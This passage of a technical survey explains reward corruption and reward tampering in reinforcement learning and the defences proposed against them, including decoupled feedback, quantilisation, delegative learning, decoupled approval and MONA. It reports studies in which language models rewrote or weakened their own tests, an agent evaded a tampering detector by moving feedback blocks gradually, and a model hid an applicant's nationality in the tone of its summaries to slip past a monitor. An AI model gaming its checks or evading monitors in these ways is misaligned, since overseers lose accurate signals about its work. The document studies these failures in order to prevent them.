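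The last gap is that the proofs often rely on the agent visiting every state. This is impossible if there are infinitely many states, so the agent has to generalise from those it has seen. The same difficulty arises in practice for a language model, which will only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible answers to its prompts.

### Corrupt feedback MDPs

A CRMDP supplies only rewards, but agents can also learn from demonstrations, advice or answers to questions. Kumar and colleagues therefore generalised it to a *corrupt feedback MDP*. Each step works as follows:

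1. In state s, the agent takes an action and also submits a query k. The query might be about the action it is taking or about a different one.
2. A feedback function δ, which the agent's designer chooses, gives the true feedback d = δ(s, k).
3. The action takes the agent to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, d), where c is the corruption function.

Since c depends on the state that the action leads to, an action can change the feedback about itself. If the robot asks its owner to rate tampering with the device and tampers with it at the same time, the rating arrives through the altered device. This kind of corruption can affect an ordinary reinforcement learning agent at every step, because the agent always queries the action it takes. The offset that Uesato and colleagues add to all feedback in a given state is a simple example of c.

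The model also separates two jobs that an ordinary reward function combines. The true reward still defines the task and measures how well the agent does it, but designers can use any kind of feedback to teach the agent.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish between *secure* feedback, which the agent can't interfere with, and *accurate* feedback, which represents what the designer wants. They no longer assume that feedback is secure, but still assume that it is accurate. In the house-robot example, tampering with the device violates security, while an owner who overrates hidden dust violates accuracy. In the original CRMDP, C can represent either kind of error, so the negative results apply to both. An ordinary agent in the six rooms does equally badly whether room 6 has a broken sensor or an owner who always overrates that room.

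### Does the agent have a reason to tamper?

A CRMDP describes which states are corrupt, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that comes across a faulty sensor from one that breaks it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses that difference with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with arrows from each action to whatever it affects, and from there to the rewards. The agent can have a reason to alter the reward program only if a chain of arrows leads from an action through the program to a reward, though such a chain doesn't always give it one.

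The analysis separates the intended reward function from the implemented one and distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can alter the reward function, for example by rewriting its code or manipulating the feedback that trains it. It can also alter the function's inputs, for example when a robot covers the camera that checks for dirt. The boat race involves neither kind, because the boat exploits the scoring program as written.

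In one example, an agent on a grid is supposed to collect diamonds. Its reward program initially rewards rocks instead, but the user will correct this if the agent visits them. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the program's settings for rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises observed reward sets the program to reward both and collects both.

One remedy is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function. Installing a more generous function wouldn't improve these evaluations, so the agent has no direct incentive to do so. It may still want to protect its current function, however. An agent that foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that plans as though its current function will always guide it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. This result depends on further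 assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even without an incentive to tamper, a reward function that was wrong from the start stays wrong unless someone notices the mistake.

### Language models that altered their tests

Until recently, most examples of reward tampering were hypothetical or came from simple simulations. Two studies from 2026 show language models tampering with their reward during training on programming tasks. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models to solve programming problems and gave them access to the code that tested their solutions, without telling them to use it. By the end of training, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of its attempts at new problems. When it could no longer rewrite them, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without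 the access. Three other models rewrote the tests in 75% to 79% of attempts.

The CRMDP describes this well. Once a model has replaced the tests with code that always passes, it receives full marks however good or bad its solution is, just as C returns 1 in the shower regardless of the true reward. Designers can prevent this failure by making the tests read-only, so that the model can't reach the corrupt states. Wu and Tang agree that this is generally simpler than changing the training method. They let the model edit the tests to study what would happen, and don't present this access as typical of production systems.

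In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured true and observed rewards separately, using arithmetic puzzles that came with an editable test program. Only two of the eight models they trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles. Theorem 16 concerns the worst case, and a learner that never finds a corrupt state, or rarely visits it, may do no harm. The CRMDP does not specify how likely a real learner is to find one.

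Models that have not cheated can start to after training on a few examples of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained such models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of these models cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, though others cheated rarely or never. In the final test, one of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96.3% of the puzzles, almost always by making the test program approve any answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, so the unaltered test program approved an answer to the wrong puzzle.

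## Which assumptions make state-dependent corruption manageable?

In the six rooms, neither the ordinary agent nor the Bayesian agent could observe anything that contradicted an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues propose using decoupled feedback or choosing at random among states that look good. Other researchers have tried to detect corrupt states from sudden jumps in reward, or to let the agent hand risky decisions to an advisor.

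### Learning about a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of decoupled feedback in which an agent in state s receives feedback at every step about a randomly chosen state s′. The feedback can be blank because an evaluator may be unable to judge some states from some places.

The limited-corruption assumption carries over, except that corruption now depends on the state the agent is in when it receives feedback. In an uncorrupted state, feedback about any state s′ is either true or blank. In a corrupt state, any feedback may be false, and the error may differ from one s′ to the next. As before, the designers may know that some states are safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

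This fits faulty sensors, such as the one in the shower. It doesn't fit an owner who overrates hidden dust wherever the robot asks for a rating, so that case needs a separate analysis.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two states, each of which has a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. It observes a reward of 0 for state 1 and a reward of 1 for state 2. An ordinary agent makes each observation only in the state concerned, while the agent with decoupled feedback makes both observations in both states. The table shows how many states would have to be corrupt to produce these observations:

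| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states needed, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary agent can rule out only the last row. The agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the first, so it knows the true rewards.

Decoupled feedback still needs the limit on corruption. If both states could be corrupt, they might be corrupted in the same way, and the agent couldn't tell that world from one without corruption. Without the limit, the No Free Lunch theorem therefore applies to decoupled feedback too.

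### Outvoting the corrupt states

Theorem 19 extends the example to any finite number of states. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and for every state s′ at least one of these conditions must hold:

- The agent can receive feedback about s′ in a safe state.
- The agent can receive feedback about s′ in more than 2q different states.

There is then a policy that learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps. Feedback received in a safe state is true by assumption. If more than 2q states supply feedback about s′, at most q of them are corrupt, so more than q give the true reward. These true answers all agree, so they form a majority. The agent only has to explore until it has collected all the feedback that each state supplies.

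In the six rooms, q is 2, so the robot needs feedback about each room from at least five rooms. Suppose it can get feedback about all six rooms in every room, and rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt. In rooms 2 to 5, it learns that room 1 is worth 1 and room 6 is worth 1/6. Whatever feedback it gets in the two corrupt rooms, the correct values win by at least four votes to two, and the robot settles in room 1. If it could get feedback in only four rooms, two corrupt ones could produce a tie.

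The proof also gives an upper limit on the learning time of 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. For the six rooms, the limit is about 31,000 steps, while a robot that waited in each room until it had heard about all six would need about 90 on average. The limit grows exponentially with D and is so loose because the proof lets the agent wander at random. It shows that learning is possible but doesn't estimate how long a sensible agent would take.

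Theorem 20 shows that, under the same conditions, the Bayesian agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time. The same agent could lose 5/6 per step in the six rooms, so the improvement comes entirely from better data. To prove the theorem, Everitt and colleagues construct a simpler agent that explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs a standard algorithm whose total regret grows roughly as √t over t steps. The Bayesian agent has the lowest expected regret under its own prior. If its regret grew in proportion to t in any world that the prior allows, the simpler agent would eventually have lower expected regret, which is a contradiction.

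Both theorems assume that visiting corrupt states is tolerable, since the agent must be able to leave any state it enters. They also require the designers to know an upper bound q on the number of corrupt states.

### Which kinds of feedback meet the condition

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the condition if there is any corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward from only one place, and one is more than 2q only when q is zero. The alternative is for every state to be safe.

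*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* does somewhat better. The agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers that reward from the person's choices. If the person turns left, what lies to the left is probably worth at least as much as what lies to the right. But each choice mainly gives information about places within a few steps, so the agent may not get feedback about a given state in more than 2q places.

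Everitt and colleagues report that safety researchers disagreed about whether such an agent was vulnerable to corruption. Some argued that it has no incentive to corrupt its observations, because it uses them only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues respond with an example of two states. Whenever the agent lets the person choose the next move in state 2, it sees the person try to stay there, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The person may prefer state 2, or state 2 may distort the agent's perception while the person is actually trying to leave, which also succeeds half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the person's actions in state 1 give no evidence about which state is better. An agent that considers corruption unlikely will stay in state 2 forever, and if it is wrong, it has the highest possible regret. This example is more contrived than the shower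 example, and Everitt and colleagues grant that these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Two other sources can fully meet the condition. The first is stories, from which an agent could learn values. It can hear them in many places, and they can describe almost any situation. If it found a place where it heard only stories about its own greatness, a majority vote would still favor the stories it heard everywhere else. The second is a supervisor, who could occasionally give a careful evaluation of some situation while the agent is back in the lab. One safe state, here the lab, is then enough for the agent to learn about all the others without a vote.

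Everitt and colleagues consider the assumptions behind both lab evaluations and stories "reasonably realistic". That description seems to fit lab evaluations better. The majority argument relies on all uncorrupted feedback about a state being identical, but two sincere stories about the same deed may well disagree. A careful lab evaluation avoids that problem, provided the supervisor is right.

The theorems also assume that rewards are given for states and that the world is small enough for the agent to visit every state. For larger problems, Uesato and colleagues developed *decoupled approval*, which applies the same idea to feedback on actions.

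### Choosing at random among the best

Rich feedback is often unavailable. A *quantilising agent* needs only ordinary rewards. It explores until it has visited every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random with equal probability, and stays there. Theorem 23 bounds its regret in an easy environment where at most q of the |S| states are corrupt. The argument goes as follows:

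1. In an easy environment, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states are worth δ or more, so the agent has about (1 − δ)|S| states to choose from.
2. At most q of them are corrupt. The chance of picking a corrupt one is therefore at most q/((1 − δ)|S|), and at worst its true reward is 0.
3. Any other state on the list has a true reward of at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

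Raising the threshold leaves better states on the list but fewer of them, so a corrupt one makes up a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

The bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.36 at 4%, and 0.53 at 10%. The guarantee weakens this fast because of the square root. For a hundred rooms with two corrupt, the bound is 0.26, while the ordinary and Bayesian agents can lose 0.99. For the six rooms, it is 0.82, only slightly below the 5/6 that those agents can lose.

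The actual result can be much better than the bound. With the recommended threshold of about 0.42, the robot chooses among rooms 3 to 6. If rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, it earns 0.54 per step on average, for a regret of 0.46. If all six readings are correct, however, the robot's caution reduces its reward to 0.75, from the 1 it could have earned by trusting them.

Choosing at random can help when the corrupt states are the ones an agent would prefer. Theorem 16 works by finding the agent's favourite state and considering a world in which that state is corrupt. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that draws from a long list, because it has no favourite. If corruption struck states at random, drawing from the list wouldn't help, because every state on it would be equally suspect. Everitt and colleagues think worlds with corrupt favourites deserve attention because, in the boat race and the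 shower, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

### Why other kinds of randomness fall short

Many ordinary algorithms already act somewhat randomly. Some usually take the action they rate highest but occasionally try a random one. Others use *softmax*, which makes an action more likely the higher the agent rates it. Neither gives comparable protection, because both randomize over actions, and many actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

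Suppose one of ten buttons leads to a good state with a true reward just under 1. The other nine lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The agent rates those nine buttons slightly higher, and even pressing a button at random leads to the corrupt state nine times out of ten. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 1/2 picks randomly between the two states rather than among the ten buttons, so it reaches the good state half the time.

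The same difficulty arises when an agent can't stay in one state and has to choose among whole policies. Thousands of high-scoring policies may all get their reward from a single corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version that groups policies by the states that supply their reward. It samples only from policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states, and favours those that collect reward from many states.

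This version also has a proven regret bound, but it is often weak. An agent that spends most of its time traveling collects little reward from any one state, which forces δ close to zero. The procedure is also infeasible as written, because it begins by estimating the value of every policy. A grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves on each has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies.

### The quantilising agent on a grid

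The grid experiment in which Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile also tested quantilisation. Goal tiles were worth 0.9, empty tiles 0.1 and the corrupt tile nothing. The table gives average true rewards, with a last column calculated from the definition of the agent:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | Equal draw among goal and corrupt tiles |
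|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the value the theorem gives for one corrupt state in 25, the quantilising agent earned 0.77 when there were four goal tiles but only 0.05 when there was one.

Some decline is expected because the agent now has one good tile to draw instead of four. But the definition still implies an even chance of drawing the goal, which would give an average of 0.45. The threshold shouldn't matter, because only the goal and corrupt tiles exceed it at all three values. Chance can't account for a drop from 0.38 to 0.05 over 100 runs, so the simulated agent must have departed from the definition in a way Everitt and colleagues don't explain. The results for two and four goal tiles match an equal draw fairly well.

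None of these grids is an easy environment, which would need at least five tiles with a true reward of 0.8 or more. Theorem 23's guarantee therefore does not apply to them. The experiment instead supports the general point that quantilisation works when good states outnumber corrupt ones.

Results also vary more between runs than the averages show, because the agent draws a tile only once and then stays on it. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, an equal draw still puts the agent on the corrupt tile in one run out of five, and it earns nothing for the rest of that run.

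Everitt and colleagues guess that quantilisation would do well in the boat race. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so lowering the threshold slightly would admit a large range of winning strategies. An agent that hijacks its reward channel may gain a much larger advantage. The threshold would then have to be far lower to admit legitimate strategies, and quantilisation would help only if hijacking strategies are rare among those that meet it.

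### Sampling from what people would do

Quantilisation comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose paper appeared in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Taylor's original version starts from a trusted *base distribution* over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, instead of treating all options as equally plausible. The agent ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top part of the distribution, say the top tenth.

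The guarantee holds because keeping only a tenth of the distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. If people would do something disastrous in one case out of a million, the agent does it in at most one out of 100,000. Its expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, or a hundred times if it samples from the top hundredth. Taylor also proves that no other method achieves more expected utility under the same limit on cost.

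This version assumes that people rarely do the harmful things that the reward function overlooks, rather than assuming a cap on the number of corrupt states. MIRI notes that Taylor found it behaves poorly when decisions are repeated. One reason is that the increases in probability multiply. Choosing from the top tenth can make an action ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so six independent choices can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely.

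*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes a further condition explicit. The stated reward may overestimate how good an action is by any amount, but there must be a limit on how far it can underestimate it. Suppose people sometimes take an action with a large hidden benefit and equally often take one with an equally large hidden harm, so that the average hidden harm is zero. If only the harmful action ranks in the top tenth, the agent causes the harm without the benefit that offset it. Without a limit on the hidden benefit, the hidden harm could also be of any size. Carey proves that in this case only pure imitation of people has any guarantee.

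Adding a bonus for human-like actions to the reward is no substitute for quantilization. The blog post *when to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximising this combined reward still tends to settle on one fixed action, and all the hidden harm may come from that action.

Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a jumping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and move ahead. The quantilising agents learned from recorded human play and beat a conventional reinforcement learning agent on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, sampling from the top hundredth did substantially better on the robot task, but quantilisation did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The agents only approximated the distribution they were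 meant to sample from, which may explain the result. The experiments support staying close to human behaviour more strongly than they support quantilisation in particular.

### Looking for spikes

A learner may also be able to recognise corrupt states by sudden jumps in reward. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) considers environments where the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt states stand out as spikes. Its algorithm identifies the corrupt states, after which any common reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the best policy.

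This works with ordinary rewards, but it requires a meaningful measure of distance between states, and the true reward must vary smoothly over that distance. On the grid above, a goal tile worth 0.9 among empty tiles worth 0.1 is nearly as sharp a spike as the corrupt tile. Corruption that spreads evenly over a region might produce a spike only at the region's edge.

The result also requires that some optimal policy avoids the corrupt states, because detecting a false reward doesn't reveal the true one. In the six-room example, the best room was corrupt. A robot that correctly avoided rooms 1 and 6 would settle in room 5 and lose 1/6 per step, which is much better than losing 5/6 but isn't optimal.

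### Leaving decisions to an advisor

All the methods so far let the agent explore freely, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. In a corrupt state, both the reward and the advisor become unreliable, so the agent has to stay out of such states from the start. The proof assumes that it begins in an uncorrupted state and that, in every uncorrupted state:

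- The advisor never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt state.
- The advisor never takes an action that permanently destroys long-run value.
- The advisor has at least some fixed, positive chance of taking a nearly optimal action.
- Some nearly optimal action is certain not to lead to a corrupt state.

The agent also starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each with its own description of the advisor. Any two worlds must have the same reward in every situation that is uncorrupted in both. The agent acts on its own only if, in every world it still considers plausible, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor, whose action helps it rule out some worlds.

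An advisor who meets only these conditions may perform badly, since their chance of taking a nearly optimal action can be small. The agent can still become nearly optimal. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, averaged over time, is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor, so it approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more detailed bound for a simpler problem, in which there are traps but the agent knows the reward function. The agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Making it 16 times as long halves the bound on average regret and only doubles the bound on how often the agent needs to delegate. But the regret bound grows at least as fast as the number of possible worlds to the power of 1.5. With 100 worlds, that factor alone is 1,000, so the bound is uninformative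 for horizons shorter than about a trillion steps, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant.

The demands on the advisor are a more basic obstacle. Kosoy calls them "unrealistic for humans in the real world" because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. An agent trained this way can learn to do ordinary work better than its advisor, but the proof doesn't cover using the agent to prevent disasters that the advisor couldn't prevent alone.

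## Does asking about actions not taken remove the incentive to tamper?

The house robot can learn its owner's real opinion of tampering by asking about it while doing something else. Uesato and colleagues turn this idea into a training algorithm called *decoupled approval*. At every step, the agent takes one action, asks about a second, independently sampled action, and learns only from the answer.

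The answers are *approvals*, which score a proposed action with its later consequences taken into account. The agent can therefore be *myopic*, picking the action with the highest approval now and ignoring all later feedback, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

A simpler scheme would have the agent describe each action and wait for a score before acting. An action that tampered with the feedback could not then affect its own score, but an evaluator would have to respond before every step. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection while letting the evaluator respond later.

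### The algorithm

The main version is a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π directly. It relies on the *score function*, ∇log π(k | s), which is the direction in which to change θ to make action k more likely in state s. The algorithm starts with all parameters at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy and take it. Independently draw a second action k, the query, from the same policy.
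3. Arrive in the next state s′ and receive the answer d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where δ(s, k) is the evaluator's true approval of k and c is the corruption function.
4. Change θ by α · d̃ · ∇log π(k | s), where α is the learning rate.

A high answer makes k more likely in future. The update doesn't include the action a, although a can still affect d̃ by determining s′. If the agent always asked about the action it was taking, so that k = a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient algorithm trained on approval.

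### Why the offset cancels

The proof assumes the simple form of corruption introduced earlier, in which each state adds a fixed offset of any size. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), where the offset c(s′) is the same whatever the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues call this *additive query-independent corruption*.

Proposition 7 states that the expected update is then exactly what it would be without corruption. Write g(k) for the score function:

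1. The expected update, leaving out the learning rate, is E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · g(k)]. This splits into E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] and E[c(s′) · g(k)].
2. The offset depends on a, through s′, while g(k) depends on k. The agent draws a and k independently, so the second part equals E[c(s′)] · E[g(k)].
3. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇π(k | s)/π(k | s). Averaging it over the policy gives E[g(k)] = Σ π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s)/π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s), which is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities.
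4. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the second part disappears.
5. What remains is E[δ(s, k) · g(k)]. Since k comes from the same policy as a, this is the ordinary policy gradient for uncorrupted approval.

Standard learning fails at step 2. When k = a, the offset and the score function depend on the same action, so the average of their product can be nonzero.

### The house robot again

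Suppose that the owner judges everything correctly, including hidden dust, and that each day starts afresh. Approval is then 1 for cleaning, 0.2 for hiding dust and 0 for tampering. Tampering also adds 5 to whatever answer arrives that day. The robot keeps a numerical preference for each action and turns the three preferences into probabilities with softmax. The expected update to each preference is the action's probability times the gap between the average answer about that action and the average answer overall.

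If the robot starts with equal probabilities, it tampers on a third of days. With decoupling, the offset therefore adds 5/3 to the average answer about every action:

| Action | Average answer, standard | Change in preference, standard | Average answer, decoupled | Change in preference, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 1 | −0.36 | 2.67 | +0.20 |
| Hide dust | 0.2 | −0.62 | 1.87 | −0.07 |
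| Tamper | 5 | +0.98 | 1.67 | −0.13 |

Standard learning pushes the robot towards tampering, while decoupled learning pushes it towards cleaning. The changes in the last column would be the same if tampering had no effect on the device.

Standard learning can go wrong with an offset smaller than 5. Uesato and colleagues show that an agent trained on approval for its own actions prefers tampering when the offset times the extra chance of causing it exceeds the approval lost. Tampering lowers the robot's approval by 1 and always works, so any offset above 1 is enough. If it worked one time in ten, the offset would have to exceed 10.

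Decoupling cancels the offset only on average. On some days the robot tampers, asks about tampering, gets an answer of 5, and becomes more likely to tamper. On others it tampers, asks about cleaning, and gets 6. At the start, this gives the answers a standard deviation of about 2.4. The robot then needs about 110 answers on each action to rank cleaning above hiding dust as reliably as 20 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 would. The noise decreases as the robot tampers less.

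### A trap in the Q-learning version

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which here moves its estimate of an action's value towards each new answer. Drawing the action taken and the action asked about independently each day was not enough, because the two become correlated over a training run as the policy changes. When the current estimates favour tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated answers.

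The remedy is to make larger updates for actions the agent seldom asks about, so that the offset shifts every estimate by the same expected amount at each step. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval.

One experiment tested this with two actions, one with an approval of 1 and the other with an approval of 0 but an offset of 10. The corrected algorithm favoured the better action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling. The policy gradient version needs no such correction and succeeded in 95 runs. In the others, it explored too little because its initial preferences were so unfavourable.

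They also generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, in which corruptions were larger than rewards. The decoupled policy gradient agent earned at least 80% of its evaluator's true return in all of them, while the version without decoupling did so in 35%.

### Collecting apples in REALab

The larger test took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. Feedback reaches the agent only through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents a number, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, while moving the other, called the base block, corrupts all later feedback in that episode.

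The agent sees the world in first person and has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

No person gave feedback. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent with secure rewards, which it could not alter. They then used its value estimates as the evaluator, so that the approval of an action was its estimated value minus the average over all actions. This evaluator received no training to penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Most results average two training runs:

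| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate probably came from accidental collisions. The decoupled policy gradient agent had the same rate.

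Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The standard agent used Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the other Q-learning agents, where tampering fell from 78% to 26% with myopic approval and to 12% with decoupling. Myopia removes the incentive to seek out chances to tamper. The approval agents gathered apples as intended and threw the blocks only when they came across them. Decoupling also removes the reward for tampering when such a chance comes up. But myopia alone doesn't explain the first drop, because the approval agents also received far more informative feedback, from a network that had already learned the task.

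With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, a much larger change than the variation between runs, which was less than 3%. Return rose from 13.4 to 13.7, which is too small a change to mean much. On a second task, which used an evaluator trained to avoid tampering, every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, so there was almost no tampering for decoupling to remove.

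Penalising tampering directly worked much worse. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught all tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector flagged tampering. The new agent learned to shift the two blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and evaded the detector in 46%.

### Where the assumptions give way

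Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback only on questions about themselves. Suppose tampering made the device add 5 to answers about tampering and didn't change other answers. If the robot tampers with probability p, the average answer about tampering is 5p, which exceeds the answer of 1 for cleaning when p is above 0.2. A robot that starts with equal probabilities would therefore learn to tamper, while one that starts by tampering on 2% of days would get an average answer of 0.1 about tampering and learn to clean. Uesato and colleagues suspect that guarantees could still hold if the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandising actions. This may explain their success in REALab, which doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption either.

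The theory is also mostly limited to small problems in which the agent can treat each state separately. Proposition 7 gives the right average direction for updating any policy, but a neural network that follows it may still settle on a poor policy or generalise badly to states it hasn't seen.

The evaluator also has to be accurate, since the agent learns whatever the evaluator approves of. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, argues in the Alignment Newsletter that this is fairly easy in the case of tampering, because the evaluator only has to recognise that an action doesn't help with the task, not that it would corrupt the feedback. The robot's owner can give tampering a 0 because it leaves the floor dirty. Judging actions that never happen may be harder in other respects, because the evaluator has to imagine the result. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than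 people could answer questions about.

Shah mainly objects that the experiments undo all tampering at the end of each episode. Under the paper's assumption, even a permanent offset would do no harm, because it would raise all answers equally. But an assistant that overwrites its user's ratings with top marks destroys the information in them. If even one such act is unacceptable, declining to reinforce it comes too late. Shah thinks the method could help more with future systems that reason about an action before trying it.

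### Myopic approval for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the myopic half of this approach to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises the immediate reward for its current action plus an evaluator's estimate of how much that action improves future prospects. Later rewards never influence earlier actions. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

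In a causal influence diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows lead from an action to every later state and reward, so the agent can have a reason to influence all of them. Under MONA, the arrows lead only to the current reward and the current approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the evaluator about the action it is taking. Decoupling is meant to remove the part of this incentive that comes from actions corrupting the channel that carries their own approval.

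In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were correct but was not instructed to check that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA and the same feedback, it earned less observed reward but did better on proper tests it never saw in training.

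In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality determined the right answer in this artificial data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass nationality on through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

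Neither result shows that MONA prevents hacks within a single step. The programming model could still write code that hard-coded the expected outputs, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering its users. The results also don't prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacks, because an agent may happen to take the first step of one for other reasons.

### What the evaluator has to get right

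MONA's evaluator doesn't need to detect reward hacking, but it must rate the first step of a hack lower than the honest alternative. If it rates them equally, training gives the model no reason to prefer either. Filan (2025), in *43*, a podcast interview with MONA co-author David Lindner, raises this problem for the programming task, where trivial tests can be correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that this was probably the main reason training didn't favour trivial ones. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone.

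More foresight can make an evaluator worse. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a summary on the result when a frozen copy of the model used it to make the loan decision. Summaries that hinted at nationality led to higher scores and so received more approval, and the hack returned. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed that such summaries led to high scores. The general danger, according to Filan, is that an evaluator foresees that an outcome will look good but misses the bad means of reaching it. Lindner agreed that MONA fails in this case, but he expects that evaluators will more often foresee both the outcome and the means, or neither.

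The simulated evaluator in REALab had excellent foresight, and its approval did not pick up errors from corrupted rewards because it had learned to predict true rewards. If it had learned to predict observed rewards instead, the errors in those rewards would have carried over into its approval.

Developers must also decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggests the longest period in which the model could not do catastrophic harm, such as an hour of research instead of a day. Longer steps allow better strategies but leave more room to tamper. Uesato and colleagues give this risk of tampering as a reason to add decoupling when single actions are large. With decoupling, the evaluator would have to judge an hour of work that the agent proposed but never did.

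Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested evaluators that had to learn what to approve. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. In results released with the original MONA paper, an ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of episodes. A MONA agent with ideal approval never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

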